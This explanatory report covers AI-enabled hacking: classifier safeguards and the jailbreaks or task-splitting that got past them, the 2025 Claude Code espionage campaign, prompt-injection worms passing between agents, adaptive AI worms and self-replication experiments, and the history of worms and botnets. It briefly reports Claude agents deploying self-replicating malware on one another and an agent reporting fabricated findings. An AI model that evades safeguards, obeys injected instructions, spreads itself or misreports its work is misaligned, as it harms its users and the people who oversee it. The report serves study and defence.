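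Besides being more selective, the 2026 system by Cunningham and colleagues needed about a fortieth of the computing of a single classifier that reads every exchange. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, testers made about 198,000 attempts to get it to give detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak, a single method that would unlock the whole subject.

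Such contests can make a system look safer than it is. A bug bounty on the first-generation system produced one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. An intermediate version survived its own contest, but experts working outside the contest found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools. Many bypasses leave the attacker with worse answers, because a model reasons less well when it has to disguise its output. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such disguises on difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Misspelling "Viagra" had a similar drawback for spammers. However, the team expected attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

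Anthropic built these systems and ran the tests. The tests also concern weapons that very few people have an honest reason to ask about in detail, whereas hacking is harder to filter.

### When defenders ask the same questions

A program's developer and an attacker can use the same words to ask an AI model to find the program's security flaws. The request is reasonable from the developer but dangerous from the attacker, and a good answer can be the same for both. Mail filters seldom face this problem, because hardly anyone wants spam.

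Anthropic chose to block doubtful requests when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier model. Blocked requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, much as a mail provider sends a doubtful email to the junk folder instead of deleting it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's figure that this affected under 5% of sessions. That ceiling is a hundred times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, though it covers biology and chemistry as well as hacking and counts sessions rather than requests.

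Despite the wide margin, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone for almost three weeks, until 1 July. The bypass appears to have been minor, because Anthropic's own tests then showed that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. A new classifier blocks the Amazon technique over 99% of the time, but it also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

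Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a similar experience. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) describes how classifiers sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills, and how users reported dozens of false positives. After repeated flags, all of an account's requests could go to the weaker model until the user proved a legitimate purpose or the restriction expired. A rule based on account history will restrict honest security researchers in this way, because their work repeatedly triggers false alarms.

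*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testing organisations that could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some withheld their own test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. Companies need stored conversations to review accounts over time, so better detection means less confidentiality.

Newer models still have this problem. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5.2 to expect high rates of switching in security work. The classifiers also read files and search results, so an analyst who asks the model to examine a suspicious file can trigger them even if the request itself contains nothing suspicious. Verification only partly helps, because the programme open to defenders covers the weaker Opus models, while the fullest hacking abilities go to a small group of vetted partners.

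### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) gives the fullest account.

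The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary open-source tools for testing networks. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small jobs for several copies of the agent. The operators posed as employees of a security firm testing its clients' defences. Scanning a server or checking whether a password works is a normal part of such a test, so each job looked legitimate and did not reveal the purpose of the whole attack.

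In one sequence, the agent spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing and testing an exploit, and exploring the network after breaking in. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the agent spent two to six hours copying a database, creating a hidden account for later use and sorting the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. A person needed five to twenty minutes to approve what the group would take. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. The agent also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

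The cover story worked long enough for the campaign to begin. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. Its investigators took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying affected organisations. Guru and colleagues later gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 catalogued hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. The group stood out for how it chained those techniques together, which would be hard to detect with a classifier that judges one request at a time.

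Many security specialists were unimpressed. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted the low success rate and pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check their systems for the same attackers. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked which tasks the AI had sped up and how often people had to step in. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture"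 were manipulating him.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, conceded to CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest step and that people did it. But he estimated that without AI the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. He also said that Anthropic had shared the missing indicators privately with other companies and research groups.

The critics had good reason to doubt how much the AI added, because outsiders could not check the 80–90% figure. But their objections are less reassuring about filtering, because even if they are right, a group with a simple cover story used a leading company's model to break into several organisations before the company stopped it.

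### Stolen keys

Later threat reports suggest that the method spread. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise. Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks, and 69% used the model to develop malware or other tools. Only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, but these users had some of the highest risk scores.

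By September 2026 Anthropic was finding the method used in the 2025 campaign among every kind of attacker it investigated. It had also found a serious weakness in account enforcement. Companies that build software on a model get access with an API key, a secret code that identifies them and charges the use to their account. Attackers steal these keys and use the model through the owners' accounts. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of his 42 targets. He switched between keys so that his requests would blend in with the owners' requests. Associates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others.

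A stolen API key, like a home computer hijacked by the Storm botnet, lets an attacker exploit someone else's good record at that person's expense. Banning the key's account cuts off the victim, while the attacker moves on to another key. Criminals also sell stolen access through unofficial resellers, which makes it even harder to connect a series of requests to one person. OpenAI asks business customers to attach an identifier to each of their users so that it can trace suspicious traffic more precisely. This helps against a customer's rogue user, but a thief who holds the key can presumably invent identifiers.

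All the malicious hacking that Anthropic found in the period to August 2026 involved models less capable than its Fable and Mythos models. The stronger safeguards on those two may be working, but attackers may not have needed the best models, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. OpenAI says that malicious users already combine several models, accounts and platforms, so each company may see only a fragment of the work that looks harmless.

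### Models without a provider

Almost none of these checks apply to an open-weight model. The download includes the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but a user with some skill can train them out and then no longer needs to split a task into innocent-looking pieces.

The Amazon episode showed that a filter achieves little when the same ability is available elsewhere. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced Fable 5's findings. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, has released Kimi K2 models for download.

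Open models also distort the evidence about misuse. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group wanting secrecy would probably have built its own system instead of using Claude. She suspected that the attackers of 2025 wanted an audience. Whether or not she is right, a company's threat reports can cover only people who used its service and got caught, so the most careful attackers may never appear in them.

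Filters on the leading models can still give defenders months to prepare before open-weight models become as capable. OpenAI expects advanced hacking ability to become available worldwide and gives this as a reason to get its strongest models to trusted defenders before attackers catch up.

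## Why did fast internet worms become rare, and could AI agents bring them back?

Fast internet worms became rare mainly because ordinary computers stopped accepting unsolicited connections from the internet, and because exploits that could still get through became too hard for hobbyists to write. AI could bring worms back by writing those exploits, or an AI agent could steer a worm and look for whatever weakness each machine has. Researchers have built worms of the second kind, but these spread far more slowly than the worms of the early 2000s.

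### The arithmetic of an outbreak

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code Red began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Each infected machine tried internet addresses at random, and within fourteen hours the worm had infected almost 360,000 machines. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, describe such an outbreak with an equation from the study of infectious diseases:

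d*i*/d*t* = *βi*(1 − *i*)

Here *i* is the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected by time *t*, and the left-hand side is the rate at which that fraction grows. The contact rate *β* is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per second. The factor 1 − *i* is the fraction still uninfected, which matters because a probe that lands on an infected machine achieves nothing. For a worm that picks addresses at random,

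*β* = *rN*/2³²

where *r* is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³², about 4.3 billion, is the number of possible addresses. The solution is an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

*i*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*t* − *T*)))

*T* is when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Well before *T*, the number of infections doubles every 0.69/*β* seconds. Later, growth slows because more probes hit already infected machines.

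The Slammer worm of 25 January 2003 had a very high contact rate. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and, at 376 bytes, fit in a single packet. An infected machine could send that packet to one address after another without waiting for replies, so the capacity of its connection was the main limit on its speed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that each infected machine sent an average of 4,000 probes a second early in the outbreak. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives a *β* of 0.07 and a doubling time of about 10 seconds. The measured doubling time was 8.5 seconds, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red.

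If nothing had slowed it down, the Slammer worm would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or some 140 seconds. On a logistic curve, which accounts for the worm running out of new machines to infect, it would have reached half the machines by then and 90% about half a minute later. In practice, Slammer clogged the networks it spread through and took about ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. It had no destructive code, but the congestion led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines.

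Slammer exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for six months. Many network operators began blocking the worm within an hour. That relieved the congestion but prevented hardly any infections, because Slammer had already reached almost every machine it could.

### How fast containment would have to be

People could not have stopped Slammer, but automatic systems might have done better. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated two kinds against a worm like Code Red. An address blocklist blocks traffic from machines known to be infected, while a content filter recognises the worm's code and blocks it from any address. If every machine on the internet took part, the blocklist would have to react within 20 minutes of each infection to keep the worm below 1% of vulnerable machines for a day. The content filter would have two hours, because one sample of the worm is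 enough to block every later copy.

Faster worms leave less time to respond. Even with content filtering, there would be only about two minutes to stop a worm that makes 1,000 probes a second. Slammer probed faster than that but had fewer possible victims, so it was roughly equivalent to a simulated worm making 830 probes a second.

A containment system would also have to cover nearly the whole internet. With a two-hour reaction time and filters at three-quarters of customer networks, the simulated Code Red still infected more than a quarter of its targets. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5%. But when the team raised the worm's speed to 100 probes a second, filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep it below 18%, however quickly they reacted, because the worm still spread over the 0.3% of routes they did not cover.

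Moore and colleagues thought containment was the most promising defence because they expected software flaws to remain common and patches to take days to develop. Granneman's *The math behind Flash Worms* quotes a worse forecast, a 2004 simulation in which a worm with a ready-made list of targets reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. Nobody built an internet-wide containment system, yet no such worm appeared.

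### Why the outbreaks stopped

Halstead and Righetti (2026) write in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that from 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. They attribute the later decline in such worms to better security and note that states have carried out the recent major attacks.

The most important improvement was probably a firewall that was on by default. Windows XP had included one since 2001, but users had to switch it on. In August 2003, the Blaster worm infected hundreds of thousands of machines through a service that few home users needed to expose. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned the firewall on, which blocked most unsolicited connections from other machines. This protected people who knew nothing about security, even from flaws that nobody had yet discovered.

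Home routers had a similar effect by accident. A router lets several devices share one public internet address by keeping track of which device made each request. When a laptop requests a web page, the router sends the reply to that laptop. A worm's packet doesn't answer any request, so the router normally drops it.

In the model, firewalls and routers reduce *N*, which makes an outbreak slower as well as smaller. If they had hidden 95% of Slammer's targets, its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to nearly three minutes, and it would have infected about 3,750 machines instead of 75,000. It would still have finished spreading in under an hour, too quickly for people to stop it, but would have done much less damage.

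Automatic updates also reduce *N*, but only if the software's maker knows about the flaw and the update arrives before the worm. That was enough against many of the old worms, which often exploited flaws that already had a patch.

Memory protections made exploits harder to write. Slammer sent the database program more data than it had set aside room for, and the excess overwrote part of the computer's memory, causing the program to run the worm's code. Later versions of Windows blocked code from running in areas meant for data, and loaded programs at random positions in memory so that attackers could not know where to find the code they needed. Skilled attackers can get round both protections, but a wrong guess often crashes the target program. Such crashes are a serious drawback for a worm because it has to work unattended on thousands of machines.

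Motives also changed. Many early worm authors wanted the fame of making the news. Once attackers could make money by sending spam from hijacked computers, they did better if the owners noticed nothing. Max Heinemeyer of the security company Darktrace told the business magazine Raconteur that police around the world would pursue anyone who released a major worm, and that defenders would soon learn to block it.

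These causes are hard to separate by timing, because Service Pack 2 also introduced a memory protection feature and prompted users to turn on automatic updates, just as botnets were becoming profitable. Later outbreaks provide better evidence.

### WannaCry

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. The WannaCry worm used it in May, locking people's files and demanding a ransom, and NotPetya used it in June. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many machines still lacked it. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

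Big worms returned within weeks of a suitable exploit becoming public, which suggests that they had been rare more for lack of such an exploit than for lack of people willing to release a worm. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the user, gives the attacker extensive control and works on widely used software. Most of the experts they surveyed agreed that developing an elite exploit is much harder than any other part of making a big worm.

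Default protections such as routers and firewalls shielded most home computers from WannaCry. But computers inside organisations such as Britain's National Health Service routinely accept file-sharing connections from one another, so once the worm got in, it could spread freely among unpatched machines.

The WannaCry attackers demanded $300 or more per computer but collected only about $140,000. They had left a kill switch in the code, apparently by accident. Before locking any files, the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the address to study the worm, which halted the outbreak about seven hours after it began. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused around $100 billion in damage.

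WannaCry and NotPetya are weaker evidence of criminals' motives, because Western governments blame North Korea for the first and Russia for the second. A gang that makes its money from ransoms might still have preferred to use EternalBlue quietly.

### The npm worms

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the public registry where JavaScript developers download packages of code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the developer's other packages and published them as new versions, which other developers then downloaded. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, counted more than 500 infected packages. A second version in November infected hundreds more and exposed stolen secrets in over 25,000 online code repositories.

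The protections that had made worms rare did little to stop the npm worm. Firewalls and routers let it through because the victims' own computers had requested it. It used stolen keys instead of a memory flaw, and automatic updates helped it spread by fetching infected versions. But GitHub owns the npm registry, so it could delete the infected packages and tighten the rules for the keys used to publish them, whereas no single company could have removed Code Red.

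### Worms that pass from one AI agent to another

AI assistants have given worms another way around firewalls. An assistant that reads email may obey instructions hidden in a message, because the model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text through the same channel. In 2024, researchers from Intuit, Cornell Tech and the Technion used this weakness to build Morris II, a worm named after the Morris worm of 1988. According to Raconteur, the researchers' emails made AI assistants send spam, leak personal data and pass the same instructions on to other assistants.

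Newer agents keep files between sessions, which can make an infection last. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a message that gets an agent to save the worm's instructions in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session. The infected agent then sends the message to other agents. If one refuses, the infected agent can try again with different wording. Such a worm needs no software exploit, but it can infect only machines where someone runs a suitable agent. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that existing examples worked on particular agent platforms and could not adapt to others.

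### A worm that finds its own way in

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that attacks ordinary computers. It combines an open-weight model from 2025 with a program that gives the model tools, a memory and public information about software flaws. The model fits on one high-end graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. On each machine it targets, the worm checks what software is running, guesses at a weakness, tries to exploit it, and changes its approach if that fails. Once it controls the machine, it installs a copy of itself. Copies on machines without a GPU send their queries to the model on a machine that has one.

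The team released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Windows and Linux systems and smart devices, in 15 runs of seven days each. On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. Attempts to exploit a machine failed 56% of the time, usually because the model had written faulty code, but other copies could try the same machine again. The worm also used public advisories to work out how to exploit flaws disclosed after the model's training, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with those flaws.

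For a worm like this, *N* includes every machine with any weakness the agent can use. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 machines and there are 20 common weaknesses, each present on a random 5% of the machines. A worm with one exploit can infect 50 machines, while a worm that can use all 20 weaknesses can infect about 640. Eliminating the weakness the first worm uses would stop that worm but would protect only about 19 machines from the second.

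*"You can't patch your way out of it"* (Page, 2026) is true of any single patch, but broad maintenance still helps. If the organisation made each of the 20 weaknesses half as common, the adaptive worm could infect about 400 machines instead of 640.

Content filters would also lose much of their advantage if each break-in looked different. Moore and colleagues wrote in 2003 that a content filter might do no better than an address blocklist against a worm whose code changed with every infection.

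However, the laboratory network was easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could connect to every other machine, and none ran antivirus or monitoring software. In the main experiments the worm used a shared pool of GPUs, so it didn't have to install its model on captured machines. In separate tests, that installation worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

The worm also did not conceal its activity. It contacted its other copies through unusual ports and reused stolen passwords across many machines, and a security team could look for both signs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiment as better evidence that such worms can adapt than that they can operate covertly. It also says that patching and dividing a network into segments would still block their paths.

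### The burden of a model

An AI-driven worm needs access to a model, and a useful model is far larger than an old worm. Even heavily compressed, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 gigabytes, about 35 million times the size of Slammer. Sending it over a 100-megabit connection takes about 17 minutes. Slammer could have sent roughly 30,000 copies of itself every second over the same connection.

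An AI-driven worm also needs computing power to run its model. Guan and colleagues' worm made hundreds of model queries for each target and took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. That many queries take a lot of computing power, and the computer's owner might notice. The forum post *Adaptive agentic worms are here* points out that a worm could avoid attention by working slowly and at quiet times of day, though this would give defenders longer to find it.

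A worm doesn't need to carry an AI model if it can use one already on the victim's machine. *Import AI 432* (Clark, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind from the security company Dreadnode. Criminals had already tried part of this idea in August 2025, when malicious versions of Nx, a popular programming tool on npm, prompted AI coding assistants on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys. That malware did not spread by itself.

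An attacker could also use a model over the internet. *Personality self-replicators* observes that some agents consist of a few text files plus access to an outside model, so they can copy themselves very easily. The attacker could get that access with stolen API keys, but the AI company can monitor the traffic and cancel the keys.

In October 2026 Anthropic tested whether a worm could run its own model on cheap household devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, where it ran slowly. They then placed an AI-driven worm on a simulated network of eight such devices. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model too large to run on the boxes, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models, including the one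 that fit on the boxes, managed individual steps but could not complete the sequence. Anthropic expected small models to be able to complete it by the end of 2026.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the test was "engineered to succeed", because the researchers had told the programs to spread and left the target machines without passwords. His criticism makes the result less useful for predicting what would happen on well-run networks. It matters less for cheap internet-connected devices, many of which have poor security or none. The Mirai botnet of 2016, for example, grew by trying factory-set passwords on cameras and routers.

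Anthropic estimated that such a worm would double its number of devices every few days. If it doubled every three days, it would take about seven weeks to complete the 16 doublings that Slammer could have completed in 140 seconds. Repair could then contain the worm, because an outbreak shrinks if each infected machine infects fewer than one other before somebody cleans it. To achieve that, defenders would need to clean machines and fix their weaknesses within about four days on average. A company with a security team could probably do so, but few people would notice that their television was infected. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that there would be "no centralized point to shut off".

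### Outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports an AI-driven worm spreading outside a laboratory. One commenter on the forum post guessed that there was a 20% chance of seeing one by the end of 2026 and an 80% chance by the end of 2027. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* covers another experiment, in which the safety group Palisade tested whether AI models could copy themselves to other computers. Hacking specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

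AI agents may also produce worms that nobody asked for. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment with three copies of one Claude model. Each was told to convert the same program to a different programming language, and the agents eventually used self-replicating malware against one another. Like the AI Security Institute's incident with the open-source project, this was a malfunction rather than misuse.

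### An old-fashioned worm with an AI-written exploit

An AI could write a worm's exploit in advance, so the worm itself would not need to carry a model. It could then be nearly as small and fast as Slammer and spread faster than people could respond. It would still depend on one flaw, as WannaCry did, and default firewalls would keep it from reaching many machines.

Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and skilled forecasters about this danger, finishing in January 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview appeared. When respondents were asked to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so the figures are rough. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and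 the median forecaster in 2029, dates that Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative. GPT-6 Astra has since found zero-days in operating systems, though finding a flaw that a worm can use on millions of machines is a narrower task.

Most respondents thought that giving vetted defenders a model four months before its open-weight release would reduce the risk. Several doubted that four months was long enough. WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited, and Slammer struck six months after the patch for its flaw.

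## What did taking down botnets achieve?

Takedowns cut botnet operators off from the machines they controlled, usually for weeks or months and occasionally for good. They did much less to clean those machines, many of which stayed infected for years. When malware relies on a commercial AI model, defenders have a new option, which is to cut off its access to the model. Malware that runs its own model could leave them with little to do except clean infected machines, the part of the job they have done worst.

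### How operators give orders

The simplest botnet has one central server. Each bot carries the server's address and connects regularly to fetch commands. Anyone who analyzes a bot's code can find that address, and the police can then seize the server or persuade its hosting company to disconnect it.

Many botnet operators have their bots contact a domain name instead of a fixed address, so that they can point the name at a new server if they lose the old one. But the company that manages the domain can also redirect it, for instance to a server run by researchers. The bots then report to the researchers, who learn the internet address of every infected machine that connects. This is known as sinkholing.

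Some botnets generate hundreds of domain names a day so that they don't depend on a single one. The operator and the bots run the same formula on the current date, which gives them the same list of meaningless names. The bots try names from the list, and the operator needs to own only one of them. Researchers who extract the formula from a bot can calculate future lists and register the names first, but they have to register every name on each day's list.

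A peer-to-peer botnet, such as Storm, has no central server. Each bot keeps a list of other bots and passes on the orders it receives. Seizing a few machines does little damage to such a network, so researchers attack the lists. They join as fake bots and hand out the addresses of their own computers until the real bots lose touch with one another. Operators have responded by combining designs. The peer-to-peer version of Zeus, a botnet best known for stealing banking passwords, generated domain names as a backup for bots that could not find any others, according to *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen.

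### McColo and the return of spam

On 11 November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in California, after a Washington Post reporter sent them evidence about its customers. McColo hosted the command servers of several large spam botnets, and worldwide spam fell by about two-thirds almost at once.

Srizbi, the largest of these botnets, used a formula to generate backup domain names. The security company FireEye worked out the formula and registered the upcoming names for about two weeks, then stopped because of the cost. The operators registered the next names within days and regained control of their bots. By Google's measurements, spam had returned to its old volume by March 2009. If it recovered at a steady rate, the disconnection prevented about forty days' worth of spam. That was a good result for very little effort, but the computers remained hijacked,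 so the operators needed only new servers to use them again.

### The race to register Conficker's domains

Conficker forced defenders to register domains on a much larger scale. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, and a third of machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Every day the bots tried 250 new domain names under eight endings such as .com. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that run the domain name system formed a working group to register or block every one of these names (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015, *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*).

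The group mostly succeeded, but two small errors in March 2009 let the attackers update part of the botnet to a new version. It generated 50,000 domain names a day under more than a hundred endings, and could also pass updates from bot to bot. Each updated bot tried only 500 of the names, so a single registered domain would have reached about 1% of these bots on a given day. That also made it harder for the attackers to reach their own bots, which is presumably why they added the bot-to-bot updates.

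In April the updated bots installed a fake antivirus program that cost $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it. The FBI and police in several other countries arrested members of the ring behind it in 2011. By then the attackers had abandoned the botnet, and nobody ever used its millions of machines for the devastating attack many had feared.

### Emotet and Operation Endgame

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021, when authorities in eight countries took over Emotet's servers. Police then used those servers to send the infected computers an update that would delete Emotet on 25 April. By November 2021 Emotet was spreading again. Another botnet, TrickBot, installed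 the new version on computers it already controlled, so Emotet's operators did not need the old machines.

European and American police launched Operation Endgame in May 2024 in response to this kind of mutual help. In the first round, they hit several botnets at once, taking down more than 100 servers, seizing over 2,000 domains and arresting four people. Later rounds targeted the botnets' successors, and the November 2025 round took down more than 1,000 servers. But Bumblebee, a target of the first round, was back by October 2024, and DanaBot, a target in May 2025, returned that November.

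These recoveries took between four and ten months, about as long as spam took to recover after McColo. If police disrupt a botnet once a year and it takes six months to recover, they keep it down half the time. To rebuild, operators have to rent servers, rewrite code and infect new machines, and AI agents could help with all of these. If agents cut the recovery to two weeks, annual operations would keep the botnet down only about 4% of the time. Police would have to prepare operations much faster, and agents might help them trace servers but can't speed up foreign court proceedings.

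### From Mirai to Kimwolf

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) found that the botnet peaked at 600,000 infected devices in 2016. The malware was stored only in a device's working memory, so restarting an infected camera removed it, but other infected devices could soon find the camera and guess its factory-set password again. In December 2017, three young Americans pleaded guilty to creating Mirai. Their convictions could not end the problem, because one of them had published the source code more than a year earlier and other people were using it to build their own botnets.

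Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, and its offshoot Kimwolf were behind the record attacks of 2025. Late that year the network company Cloudflare measured an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, nearly thirty times the size of Mirai's largest, which had reached 1.1 terabits per second. Kimwolf infected mostly cheap Android television boxes. After its operators had repeatedly lost their domains, they put the address of their command server in a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, where no domain company can alter or delete an entry. This did not protect the server itself.

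In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had compromised more than three million devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Aisuru alone had issued over 200,000 attack commands, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks*. One suspect faces charges in both Canada and the United States. But seizing servers doesn't fix the compromised devices, such as television boxes, so whoever finds the same weakness next can take them over.

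A botnet can outlast its operators. Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers and video recorders, received an update in late 2023 that replaced the malware with a harmless program. Nobody knows whether its creators or the Chinese authorities sent it. Nearly two years after this update, which many people described as a complete takedown, Mohammed and colleagues still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day. Earlier studies had found between 10,000 and 20,000. The devices kept infecting others without anyone in charge, through old flaws that owners had never patched.

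### Machines that nobody cleaned

Conficker is the best test of how fast people clean up infected machines, because its attackers had gone and its sinkhole kept recording infections. The sinkhole logged 223 million internet addresses in 2009, far more than the number of infected machines, because many home connections change address every few days. Asghari and colleagues therefore used hourly counts. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 0.9% a week, or 37% a year. At that rate, half are still infected after eighteen months and a tenth after nearly five years. Almost a million machines were still infected in 2014. In many countries, the infections disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows they depended on, so the owners of infected machines seem to have been less likely than average to replace their computers.

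Internet providers seemed the obvious choice to help, because they know which customer is using an IP address and can contact that customer or restrict the connection. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) examined 138 million IP addresses that had sent mail to a spam trap between 2005 and 2008. Ten providers accounted for about 30% of the addresses and 50 for over half, and persuading 50 companies to act is much easier than persuading millions of computer owners.

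The same research suggested that providers had room to improve. The Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (2010) reports that similar providers could differ tenfold in their number of infected machines, and that the gaps were stable over time. One provider with more than four million customers told van Eeten that it contacted about 1,000 of them a month. If only 1% of its customers had an infected machine, it would have needed over three years to contact each of those customers once. Its reluctance made economic sense, because it paid for the support calls while most of the benefit went to people elsewhere who received less spam. Some providers took the cheaper step of blocking the channel that bots used to send mail directly. Spam dropped, but returned to its old level within about a month as the bots switched to the providers' own mail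 servers.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, set up national programmes to pass on infection data and help customers clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found that these countries did not clean up Conficker measurably faster than the rest. Providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer had an operator. Ignoring it was a mistake, because a machine open to one infection is often open to others. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, an active banking botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data. A stricter day-by-day comparison put the overlap at 6%.

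Software piracy explained far more. Other things being equal, countries with a lot of unlicensed software had peaks 5.5 times as high as countries with little, probably because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. Asghari and colleagues concluded that automatic updates and clean-ups are among the strongest tools.

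### Cleaning without asking

If owners ignore warnings, someone else could clean their machines. An unknown programmer tried this in August 2003, a week after Blaster appeared, by releasing the Welchia worm. It broke into computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine. It searched for new computers so aggressively that it clogged networks, disrupting check-in at Air Canada and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Owners couldn't choose when their machines restarted, and they had no one to call if the patch broke something.

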